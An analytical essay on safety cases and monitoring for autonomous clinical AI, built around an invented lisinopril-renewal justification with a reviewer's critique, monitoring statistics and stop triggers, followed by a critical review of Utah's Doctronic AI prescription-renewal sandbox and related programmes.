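Researchers have published few safety cases for clinical AI, and most concern systems that advise a clinician. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill et al., 2025) examines software that looks for cancer in biopsy images at an NHS hospital. The software already had regulatory approval, but the researchers wrote a new safety case because regulators cannot anticipate how each hospital will combine the software with its other systems and routines. They first mapped the hospital's workflow, then searched it for hazards.

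Use of the software then exposed a hazard that its designers had not foreseen. Paterson and colleagues report that the software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map, which might lead a pathologist to underestimate the tumour. The case had to change after launch, as a good case should when use reveals a new hazard.

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* gives later results from the same project, covering 1,613 cases at three NHS centres. When pathologists saw the AI output after making their own diagnosis, they changed the diagnosis or grade of 21 of 386 patients, and five of those changes could have affected treatment. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) quotes the lead researcher's view that the NHS can roll out the technology safely "working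 alongside expert histopathologists". The evidence supports only that arrangement and gives no estimate of what would happen if nobody checked the software's diagnosis.

Dora, an automated telephone assistant, comes closer to autonomous action. It rings patients after cataract surgery and decides whether they need to speak to a clinician. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter et al., 2023) reports that Dora recognised 94% of the patients whom an ophthalmologist who did not know its decision would have flagged. The 95% interval runs from 85% to 98%, so Dora might miss as many as one in seven of these patients. In a separate review, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call needed no appointment. The developer checks the calls afterwards, and for some types of call a clinician reviews every outcome.

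Kaas and colleagues chose a broader top claim than safety, namely that nobody affected by the system could reasonably object to its use. To support it, they list the benefits, risks and loss of control for each affected group. In doing so, they found an unexpected risk to the autonomy of frontline clinicians.

Two other examples have useful structures. *Separating Technological and Clinical Safety Assurance for Medical Devices* (2023) divides the case for an ultrasound treatment into one argument that the device works as specified and another that using it treats patients safely. The lisinopril supplier could write the technical argument, and the clinic could write the clinical one. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) offers a template for automated insulin delivery that includes a patient profile, since the same dose can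 help one person and harm another.

None of this work measured whether writing the case reduced harm. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025) tried a GSN-based method on a conversational system in NHS hospitals and evaluated it through interviews. The findings suggest that the method helps teams identify failures that depend on the setting, which is encouraging, but they provide little evidence about injuries.

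### A justification for the lisinopril system

A full safety case can be long, so the people who sign it also need a version short enough to read closely. The invented text below covers a narrower system than before. Clinicians now decide all requests from patients treated at several hospitals, because these patients accounted for half of the 20 wrong renewals.

Issue 1 of the justification for automatic lisinopril renewal covers version 1.0 of the renewal software, which sends the pharmacy a 90-day prescription at the patient's current dose without a clinician checking it first. Form 2 lists the eligible patients, and clinicians decide all requests from patients with care at more than one hospital. The claim is that the remaining risk to this clinic's patients is acceptable under the conditions of use below. Four hazards remain: a patient's kidneys fail soon after a normal test, the record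 wrongly rules out pregnancy, a hospital stops the drug without the clinic knowing, or a patient runs out of tablets while waiting for a clinician. The software is estimated to wrongly renew about 10 of 18,000 requests a year, causing 0.3 serious injuries a year (range 0.1 to 1), including one death in about 33 years. Waiting adds about 0.1 injuries a year. On 2 March 2026, before testing, the clinic set two acceptance rules. The upper end of the 95% interval for the software's miss rate must be below the clinicians' miss rate, and the clinic may omit human review only if the review would cost more than three times the value of the harm it prevents. In a test on 500 unsafe requests, the software missed 14 (2.8%, interval 1.7% to 4.6%) and clinicians missed 40 (8%). Having a clinician approve every renewal would reduce serious injuries from 0.3 to 0.27 a year, but would cost 6.6 times the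 value of the harm prevented. Approving clinicians caught 10 of 100 planted errors, and a redesigned screen did not help. The weakest assumption is that the clinic files at least 95% of hospital letters within a week; in an audit of 200 letters, it filed 192 in time. The conditions of use are no more than 1,800 requests a month, same-day answers to urgent escalated requests and answers to others within two working days, a working stop switch, and monitoring as planned. The supplier's clinical safety officer signs for the software, the clinic's clinical safety officer signs for local hazards and controls, and the medical director signs to accept the remaining risk and fund the controls. The justification is due for review on 30 June 2027, or earlier if monitoring sets off a trigger.

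Each part has a job:

| Part | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Action | Ties the evidence to one software version and one group of patients |
| Claim | Gives a critic a single sentence to disprove |
| Remaining hazards | Tells the signatories what they are accepting |
| Estimate | Counts injured people, and admits that the true figure could be three times as high |
| Acceptance criterion | Shows, by its date, that the clinic did not fit the rules to the results |
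| Comparator | Reveals what patients lose when the clinic drops the check |
| Evidence | Counts unsafe requests, because safe ones cannot reveal a miss |
| Weakest assumption | Tells reviewers where to look first, and the clinic what to monitor |
| Conditions of use | Ends the permission if the clinic breaks them |
| Signatures | Limits each person's responsibility to what that person controls |
| Review date | Makes the permission expire unless someone renews it |

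The acceptance criterion combines a numerical test with a weighing of cost against harm. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) treats these as separate lines of argument, and a system can pass one and fail the other. For example, software that far outperforms clinicians may still be unacceptable without human review if that review would be inexpensive and effective.

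### How a reviewer attacks it

The reviewer should come from outside the team and try to prove the claim false. *Safe AI* (2022) recommends systematically searching for "defeaters" (facts that would undermine the argument) and constructing counter-cases. A determined reviewer would reject the justification above, although it looks careful.

She starts with where the 500 unsafe requests came from. Suppose 350 came from two neighbouring clinics, whose pharmacists tidy the records every month. The software missed five of those and nine of the 150 from the home clinic. Its miss rate at the home clinic is 6%, with an interval of about 3% to 11%. The upper end is above the clinicians' 8%, so the system fails the clinic's rule for the patients it would treat.

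The argument for leaving out human review has a different fault. The clinic used the cautious end of the interval for the software's miss rate, but the central figure of 10% for the clinicians' catch rate. With 10 catches in 100, the true catch rate could be as high as 17%, which would cut the cost ratio from 6.6 to about 3.9. The price of an injury also dates from 2003. If the current price were twice as high, the ratio would fall further, from 3.9 to below 2, and the clinic would have to keep the review. Such choices can be made without dishonesty, but the reviewer can test whether the conclusion was fixed in advance by asking which result would have led the clinic to keep the review.

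She also asks for everything that went wrong. The text mentions no failed tests, complaints or abandoned versions. Suppose the laboratory link broke for two days during the silent trial, the software used old blood results, and the team repaired the link but left the episode out. Even if the repair is sound, the episode shows that the link can break, and the estimate doesn't allow for that.

Finally, she looks for safeguards that the team has counted twice. The estimate of 0.3 injuries still assumes that pharmacists stop a quarter of the wrong renewals, although they may share the software's blind spot. If they stopped none, the figure would be 0.4. The team could make a similar mistake with the six-month limit on blood tests. The limit was active during the test on 500 requests, so the 2.8% miss rate already includes its effect, and the team must not subtract it again.

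Given these findings, the medical director should refuse to sign. The clinic needs data on more unsafe requests from its own patients and a larger trial with planted errors, and the results may show that it has to keep the review.

### Whether safety cases work

A safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that adds little to safety. The best-known warning of this, cited by Habli and colleagues, is the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also report a more basic objection from Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, and others, that there is no robust evidence that safety cases are effective. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt the method because it seems sensible, without proof that it works.

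They reply that the benefit comes from a way of thinking about safety, and that paperwork without this mindset is bound to disappoint. This may be true, but it is a weak defence because people can blame any failure on the wrong mindset.

A better reply is that critics can challenge a written case. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, on how documenting a case exposes hidden assumptions and judgements about risk. The reviewer of the lisinopril system could spot the uneven treatment of the two intervals only because the clinic had published its rules and numbers. The benefit therefore depends on a reviewer with access to the data and a director willing to refuse. Without them, the document may do harm by making an untested system look approved.

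Safety documents also go out of date. Hardian Health's *Risk Frameworks Beyond ISO 14971* describes risk files that stop changing once the product is approved, and monitoring plans that have no effect on how the maker retrains the model. Hardian Health is a consultancy that sells help with such files, but the problem it describes is real and can be remedied by monitoring.

### Turning assumptions into monitoring

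The obvious way to monitor an autonomous system is to check a random sample of its decisions. This works badly when errors are rare. Take the original system, with about 1,670 requests a month and wrong renewals in 0.1% of them. The clinic reviews 5%, or 83 requests. Then something goes wrong, and the rate triples to 0.3%. The chance that the month's sample contains at least one wrong renewal is

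1 − (1 − 0.003)⁸³ ≈ 22%

Doubling the sample to 10% raises the chance to only 39%. At 5%, the clinic would need a year of samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. By then, the system would have caused about 1.8 serious injuries instead of 0.6. A single error would not prove that anything had changed, because about 8% of monthly samples would contain an error at the normal rate.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong renewal in the sample. A reviewer who reads the same outdated record that the software used will miss many of them. If she catches half of the wrong renewals, the 22% falls to 12%. The sample therefore needs the same independent checks as the original study.

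**Targeted sampling** finds more errors for the same effort. After the error rate triples, 83 random checks have a 22% chance of finding at least one error, or 30% if they leave out escalated requests, which cannot be wrong renewals. The clinic can also concentrate on the renewals that the model came closest to escalating. If these make up a tenth of all renewals but contain half of the errors, checking 83 of them raises the chance to 83%, but errors in other renewals could go unseen. A mix of 50 targeted and 33 random checks still gives a 68% chance, and the random checks can reveal problems the team did not expect.

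**Outcome linkage** checks decisions against facts that emerge later. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), to compare AI results with pathology or the patient's final outcome where they can. The lisinopril clinic could match every renewal with later blood results, hospital admissions and maternity bookings. Suppose that 12 of the 20 wrong renewals a year involve kidney or potassium problems that the next routine blood test reveals. If wrong renewals tripled, the clinic would find about three a month from these tests, while the random 5% sample would contain one wrong renewal every four months. However, the results arrive late, and a clinician has to work out whether the kidneys failed before or after the renewal.

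The clinic can use **drift measures** without knowing which decisions were wrong. It tracks the patients' ages, the share of missing results and the share of requests that the software escalates. If the software normally escalates 30% of 1,670 requests a month, chance alone will rarely move the monthly figure by more than about 3 points, so a drop to 25% would stand out within a month. The Royal College of Radiologists lists changes in demographics, referral routes and the frequency of disease among the causes of drift. Drift is only a hint of a problem, because a new housing estate full of young families would shift the average age without harming anyone. Missing information can also mislead the clinic. If a hospital stops sending letters, its patients will look healthy even if they are ill.

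A simpler method can detect faulty updates. Every morning, the software can process 20 invented requests with known answers, including one with a potassium of 0.58. This test would show within a day if an update had disabled a rule.

### When to bring clinicians back, and when to stop

The clinic should decide what it will do about each warning before the first one arrives, because a busy team can always find a reason to wait another month. These triggers suit the narrower system in the justification:

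| What the clinic finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| It filed fewer than 95% of hospital letters on time in any month | Clinicians decide all requests until filing recovers |
| Monthly checks found two wrong renewals in a quarter | Clinicians decide all requests until the team finds the cause |
| The software escalated less than 26% or more than 34% of a month's requests | The team explains the change within a week, or clinicians take over |
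| The software answered a morning test request wrongly | The clinic stops the software and checks every renewal since the last correct test |
| The software renewed a prescription that a fixed exclusion should have blocked | The clinic stops the software and calls the patients affected |
| Two patients suffered serious injuries from wrong renewals within a year | The clinic stops the software and reassesses the whole justification |

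A more sensitive trigger misses fewer problems but causes more false alarms. With 50 targeted and 33 random checks, the narrower system would set off the trigger of two wrong renewals in 57% of quarters if its rate of wrong renewals had tripled, and in 14% if nothing had changed, which is about one false alarm every two years. A clinic that finds this too frequent can wait for a third wrong renewal, but it will then miss more real problems. If the estimate of 0.3 serious injuries a year is right, two would occur by chance in about 4% of years.

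Bringing clinicians back helps only if they check the requests independently. In the planted-error trial, clinicians who approved the software's drafts caught just 10% of the errors, so returning to that routine would change very little. Clinicians should instead decide the requests without seeing the software's answer. This takes about eight hours a week for the roughly 12,600 requests a year that the software would otherwise renew. The clinic needs to have those hours free, or the queue will grow and patients will run out of tablets.

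Any clinician or pharmacist should be able to switch the software off, but only the medical director should be able to turn it back on, after reading the findings. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that one named person be responsible for monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director. It also wants hospitals to report incidents to the regulator themselves rather than rely on the supplier.

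### After an update

The evidence in the justification applies to version 1.0. When the supplier offers version 1.1, the team follows the arrows in the safety case from the changed part to every claim that depends on it, and repeats the tests that support those claims. Even an unchanged model may need retesting. Paterson and colleagues give the example of developers compressing a model to fit a smaller computer, which can make it less accurate.

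As well as comparing overall miss rates, the team should examine each new error individually, because one potentially fatal new error may outweigh several minor improvements. For example, version 1.1 might miss 12 of the 500 unsafe requests, two fewer than version 1.0, but four of those 12 might be requests that version 1.0 caught. The test set also becomes less useful if the supplier learns which requests the software missed, because the supplier can fix those without improving anything else. The clinic should therefore keep some unsafe requests secret and add new ones each year.

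Version 1.1 can then run silently beside version 1.0 for a month. If their outputs differ on 2% of 1,500 requests, clinicians have only 30 cases to review. Reviewing these cases shows what the update changed, but not the errors both versions share.

Some regulators let makers agree on future changes with them in advance. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and what new risks could arise. The maker then doesn't need a new application to release an update that stays within the plan. Under the EU's AI Act, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment similarly don't require another one.

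A plan for the lisinopril software might look like this:

| Change | Under the plan |
|---|---|
| Retraining on newer renewals, with the same inputs, drug and patient group | Allowed, if the upper end of the interval for the miss rate stays below 8%, the software makes no new potentially fatal error in the tests, and it escalates 26% to 34% of requests |
| A stricter exclusion, such as a lower potassium limit | Allowed, if clinicians can handle the extra escalated requests |
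| A new drug, a new patient group or readings from home monitors | Needs a new application and a new justification |
| A language model that reads hospital letters | Needs a new application and a new justification |

Onitiu, Yazdanpanah and colleagues point out in *On the Legal Aspects of Responsible AI* that performance thresholds are of little use unless the maker has also set clear criteria for when to intervene. They expect any plan written in advance for software that keeps learning while in use to be incomplete or inconsistent. The lisinopril system avoids that difficulty because each version stays fixed until someone replaces it. The regulator's agreement covers only the product, so the clinic still has to check that the new version works with its own records, and the medical director has to sign again.

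## The case of AI prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask a chatbot to renew their prescriptions. Its maker, the US company Doctronic, needs special permission because Utah reserves renewals for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend specific rules while a company tests a product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, the office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025.

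Seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The evidence so far therefore comes from supervised use, and the state has to decide whether that evidence justifies ending the supervision.

### What the software may do

The form for the invented lisinopril system also works for Doctronic. These entries come from the signed agreement:

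| Field | Entry for Doctronic |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A Utah resident requests a renewal online |
| Eligible drugs | 192 listed drugs, including lisinopril, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners |
| Excluded actions | Controlled substances, new prescriptions, changes to the dose or treatment |
| Excluded patients | No list; the software escalates complex cases and safety concerns |
| Inputs | A photo of the label or bottle, the prescription history, the patient's answers |
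| Decision | Renew or escalate |
| Act and recipient | A prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days goes to the pharmacy that the patient chooses |
| Later checks by others | A pharmacist, who sees that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician |
| Time limit for answering escalated cases | None |
| Model version | None; the agreement provides for continuing updates |
| Expected volume | No forecast, and no limit after the first 1,250 patients |

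The software checks a patient's identity more thoroughly than their health. An outside identity service confirms the person's name, and image recognition compares it with the name on the label. The software then queries Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and escalates if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It judges the patient's health mostly from an interview about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and laboratory tests. A patient who wrongly says that last month's blood test was fine could therefore pass.

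Lisinopril is on the list, so the four rows of the hazard log apply. The protocol does not require a blood result that would show whether a patient's kidneys have failed since the last test (H1). The interview covers "new medical events" but does not specifically mention pregnancy (H2). If a hospital stopped the drug (H3), Surescripts may still show the old prescription as active, so the patient has to remember and report the change. Because the agreement sets no deadline for answering escalated cases, a patient could run out of tablets while waiting (H4). If the software cannot confirm a patient's identity or label, the patient gets an email address for technical support instead of a referral to a clinician.

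Reviewing renewals one at a time would miss a patient who renews for years without seeing a clinician. The agreement addresses this hazard by limiting the number of renewals allowed before a visit. However, it leaves that number to "the accepted standard of care" for each drug, and a limit defined that way tends to loosen.

### Whose name is on the prescription

The licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence. If the software follows the agreed steps, the division also treats it as meeting several duties of telehealth providers. The division exempts the software from keeping medical records and giving them to patients, but Doctronic must still log every decision, and patients can still sue.

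Each renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, who after the first phase may never have seen the request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents this as proof that an accountable practitioner is responsible for every order, and states that the licensing standards for these professionals have not changed. But in the agreement, the division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. The patient therefore has someone to sue, but the name does not show that anyone with medical training has assessed the decision.

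It is also unclear who would pay if a renewal harmed a patient. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind the AI bears the responsibility that a signing doctor normally would. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI.

### Three phases without a pass mark

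The agreement withdraws the physicians in stages and lists benchmarks for each:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before release | Share of requests that the AI approves, agreement with physicians, successful transmission to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after release | The same, plus how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
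| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

None of these benchmarks has a pass mark. According to the FAQ, a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before its review becomes lighter, but the Doctronic agreement doesn't set one. The choice of measures is a bigger problem, because the approval rate improves when the software escalates less, and a fast renewal can be wrong. Doctronic must report any complaint or injury it learns of, but no benchmark counts the unsafe requests that the AI let through.

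Under the agreement, phase one covers the first 250 patients overall. The state later changed the rule, and according to the FAQ, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Moving to phase two still requires the office's approval. The FAQ does not date the change or define the groups. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, phase one now covers at least 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250 patients.

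Requiring nine times as many cases is an improvement, but the new count has weaknesses. A drug group can reach 250 renewals mostly through its most common drugs. The cardiovascular group includes both lisinopril and spironolactone, a diuretic that raises potassium and is dangerous in combination with lisinopril, so hundreds of simple lisinopril renewals could end the review of spironolactone renewals too. Counting prescriptions instead of patients also lets one person count several times. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users return almost immediately for a second or third drug. By the rule of three, even 250 renewals without an error would be consistent with a true error rate as high as 1.2%, and repeat patients weaken the evidence further.

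Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare describes physicians reviewing a 10% sample of decisions, whereas the agreement requires them to review every decision afterwards. A physician who finds a mistake the next day can still call the patient, but a 10% sample would leave most renewals unreviewed.

No published document reports that any group has left phase one. In July, the company expected to switch to automated refills soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*), but the later Fierce Healthcare report still places it in phase one. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. According to the FAQ, the office decides whether to continue, but the FAQ does not give the outcome.

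### What the published figures show

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, which the agreement summarises. Both of the company's co-founders are among the study's authors. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, its treatment plan matched in 99.2%, and the researchers found no invented clinical facts. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's work in 36.1% of cases. The summary does not include how often they preferred the clinician's.

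The study has little bearing on renewals. Urgent care mostly involves a new complaint the patient can describe, such as a sore throat, while the danger in a renewal is often a change the patient cannot feel. Agreement on treatment also shows little about safety if most patients need the same simple advice.

The state has since published results from the first five months of phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second physician then looked at those. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give:

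| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and the second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician found it appropriate | 22 |
| AI escalated, and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, and the physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

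The rise in the agreement rate from 91% to 97% is weak evidence of safety. The second physicians reread only the renewals that the first physicians had held back, so their review could only raise the rate. They would probably have objected to some of the 655 approved renewals if they had reread those too.

These figures also allow a crude estimate of the miss rate, which the state has not published and which the 97% agreement rate does not determine. If the 193 requests that the AI rightly escalated and the 22 that neither physician would renew were all unsafe, the AI let through 22 of 215 unsafe requests, or about 10%. If all 65 requests that the first physician held back were unsafe, it let through 65 of 258, or 25%. The true rate of dangerous misses could be much lower, because a missing blood result often turns out to be normal. It could also be higher, because the physicians judged each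 case on the information that the AI had gathered and would have missed whatever the patient left out.

The physicians also worked for Doctronic. The reports give no case counts, so nobody can calculate the uncertainty. The office adds in its slides for the medical board (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*) that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a fair standard for judgement calls, but not for facts missing from the patient's history. The office has commissioned an independent evaluation, which will be much more useful if the evaluators obtain blood tests and hospital records for a sample of the approved renewals.

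About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic graded the risk in cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". This is mildly reassuring, since an AI that regularly tried to renew lethal combinations would have received worse grades. But the grades exclude errors that the physician also missed, and the absence of reported incidents during full physician review doesn't show what would happen without that review. An outside security test found weaknesses that someone trying to mislead the system might exploit, though the office considers harm to typical users unlikely.

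The data support the view that the AI is currently cautious. Physicians considered 31% of its escalations unnecessary, and the office welcomed this and wrote that it was not "rushing" to reduce them. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. Any such change would alter the miss rate, so the phase one results would no longer describe the system the state releases from review.

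### The medical board's letter and the state's reply

In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The signatories objected that they had learned of the programme only after it went live. They also argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without this patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

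The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the AI's interview mirrors a clinician's assessment. Their main argument was that the programme was already operating safely because a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

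That is a good reason not to suspend phase one. It does not answer the board's concern about later phases, because the programme is meant to remove the review that the state cites as its safeguard. The state promised that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before the review was removed, but did not define "consistent safety".

The board's argument is also incomplete because it describes how clinicians should handle a renewal, which may differ from what they do with the fiftieth request of the day. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) similarly rejects the description of renewal as a low-risk administrative task, which Doctronic's proposal depends on. Neither letter measures how often Utah's clinicians now renew unsafe prescriptions. A blinded review of the same requests, checked against an independent reference standard, would provide that rate.

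The state has since set up a working group with the board and now presents new clinical proposals to it before approval. Perrone reported in July that all five people overseeing the refill programme were AI specialists and none was a doctor.

### The argument in the May memorandum

Critics had also asked why Doctronic could renew prescriptions without a patient's health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded with its fullest defence of the programme in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. The office begins by conceding the value of the record, which can contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, allergies and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Surescripts does not reliably provide any of this information.

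**Other services also renew with little information.** The office points out that clinicians in busy practices approve refills in batches, that telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and that Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. Requiring Doctronic to have a patient's full record would therefore hold it to a higher standard than these services meet.

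The examples are real, but the memorandum gives no injury rate for any of them, so they show that limited information is common but not how much harm it causes. The pharmacist is a particularly weak comparison. Utah's rule lets a pharmacist bridge a gap with an emergency refill of a drug already on file at that pharmacy, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, whereas Doctronic would be a patient's regular source of renewals. For practices that approve renewals in batches, the office admits that precise national data are limited. The state already has a safer comparator than any of these in Doctronic with a physician approving each renewal.

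To its credit, the office acknowledges weaknesses in its own comparison. Emergency doctors can examine a patient, and a local pharmacist may know them, but neither advantage exists in a text conversation. The office also accepts that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's programme mainly treats. It concludes that the comparison is "not a complete defense" and turns to four mitigating factors.

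The drug list includes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, such as metformin, levothyroxine and lisinopril, although the memorandum says it excludes them. The memorandum's opening pages name thyroid and kidney tests among the useful contents of a record, and kidney tests are relevant to metformin and some blood-pressure drugs. The office later proposes compulsory blood tests for several other drugs on the list. This contradiction is the most serious flaw in the memorandum, because its case against requiring a full record depends on the claim that the list already removes the worst risks and a record would add only modest protection.

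**The state supervises the programme.** The office again relies on physicians approving every renewal in phase one, but this safeguard has a planned end date and cannot justify renewals issued after that date.

**Failing to take medicines kills many people.** The office cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs a year in the United States. Both figures come from a 2014 article by Iuga and McGuire, *Adherence and health care costs*. Doctronic's proposal gives the same range of costs but cites a 2017 report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These estimates cover everyone who does not take medicine as prescribed, including people who forget, dislike the side effects or cannot afford the drug. An AI renewal helps only those whose prescription has run out. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction", but he includes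 cost in that, and the article gives no source for the share. The figures show that running out of medicine is worth preventing, but not how many deaths this programme could prevent.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports in its status note that it has no robust evidence of benefit yet. This is a problem because the programme's entry test, as described in the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, requires the likely benefits to consumers to outweigh the risks of relaxing a rule. The state could start by counting the users who would otherwise have missed doses and whom a quick physician approval could not have helped.

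**The programme produces useful data.** The office argues that the "limited residual risks" are likely to be worth taking because the results will inform policy. But the next sentence of the memorandum states that nobody can yet describe the safety of such renewals with confidence, partly because the people who choose to use the service may be unusual. If so, the office cannot know that the risks are limited. Present patients bear those risks, while the data mainly benefit future ones, so the argument needs a study that can establish how safe the renewals are, which agreement rates without a comparison group cannot do.

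The office considered requiring a record or a free video appointment, recommending them and noting why patients refuse, or changing nothing. It chose to recommend them, reasoning that a requirement would add little given the drug list, that other services renew prescriptions with similar information, and that the data will be valuable. It was also concerned that a requirement would reduce access, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But those people could still use the service after the free appointment, so a requirement would exclude only patients who refuse both the record and the appointment. A better compromise would have been to require a recent blood result for every drug whose safety depends on one and change nothing for the other drugs on the list.

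### What the state changed

After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed something close to that compromise for a few drugs. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

| Subject | Proposal in May 2026 | What the state has reported since |
|---|---|---|
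| Flecainide, for heart rhythm | Remove it, along with similar drugs | Removed, as was butalbital, a sedative in a headache tablet |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, new medicines and surgery before each refill; 30 days at first; current blood results on file; a physician visit around day 90, then reviews twice a year | The slides mention a clearer process for "certain drugs" without naming them |
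| Steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a visit at day 60 and then every quarter | As above |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; a visit at day 90 | As above |
| Health records | Recommend a record link or a free video appointment | The slides list improved requirements |
| Liability | Delete the malpractice waiver, and lift the cap for renewals | The slides list updated terms; the FAQ bars broad disclaimers and requires insurance or self-insurance |

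Removing flecainide is the clearest success of the board's intervention, since it eliminates the hazard instead of relying on a patient's answers. The proposed rules for clot-preventing drugs are also good, because they specify the questions, dates and blood results. But the coverage is uneven. The memorandum does not mention ticagrelor, which also prevents clots and is on the original list. A blood test would be compulsory for chlorthalidone but not for lisinopril, which can cause a fatal potassium level.

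Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable medicines, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. TechTarget cites Mello's warning about this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Results for tablets would be weak evidence about injectables, so each added drug should start at phase one.

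The published evidence gives the state good reason to continue phase one but not enough to end it. Before ending it, the state should set a pass mark for missed unsafe requests, publish the number of cases, and require a recent kidney and potassium test before lisinopril renewals. Current users could keep the service in the meantime, with physicians continuing to approve the renewals.

### Where the later agreements differ

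Utah has also approved renewal programmes from Legion Health and August AI. According to the FAQ, they have the same basic safeguards as Doctronic's, and the three programmes' drug lists range from about 20 to about 200 drugs. August AI had not started by early October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

Nolla Health's programme goes further because its AI may issue a first prescription. It treats acne in adults with creams and gels only. Physicians approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 500 afterwards, and then check a sample.

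Several of Nolla's safeguards are better than Doctronic's. The FAQ lists patients whom the software must block or escalate, including minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and those with severe acne. The AI can choose only from approved treatments. A severe injury must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving everything. The AI must also meet a pass mark of at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed exclusions across "hundreds of cases".

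The number is an improvement, but agreement is still a weak measure, and Nolla already reports more than 96% agreement from earlier use. The rule on missed exclusions is more relevant, but its strength depends on how many patients in the test should have been excluded. If only ten were pregnant or had another listed condition, a perfect score would still be compatible with a system that misses one such patient in four.

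Renewing prescriptions is probably riskier than starting acne treatment in these two programmes, although the FAQ treats starting a treatment as the riskier action. A wrong renewal of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. A wrong acne cream will usually cause irritation that the patient notices within days, though an undisclosed pregnancy is still a hazard. The state has given the renewal programme the looser written limits.
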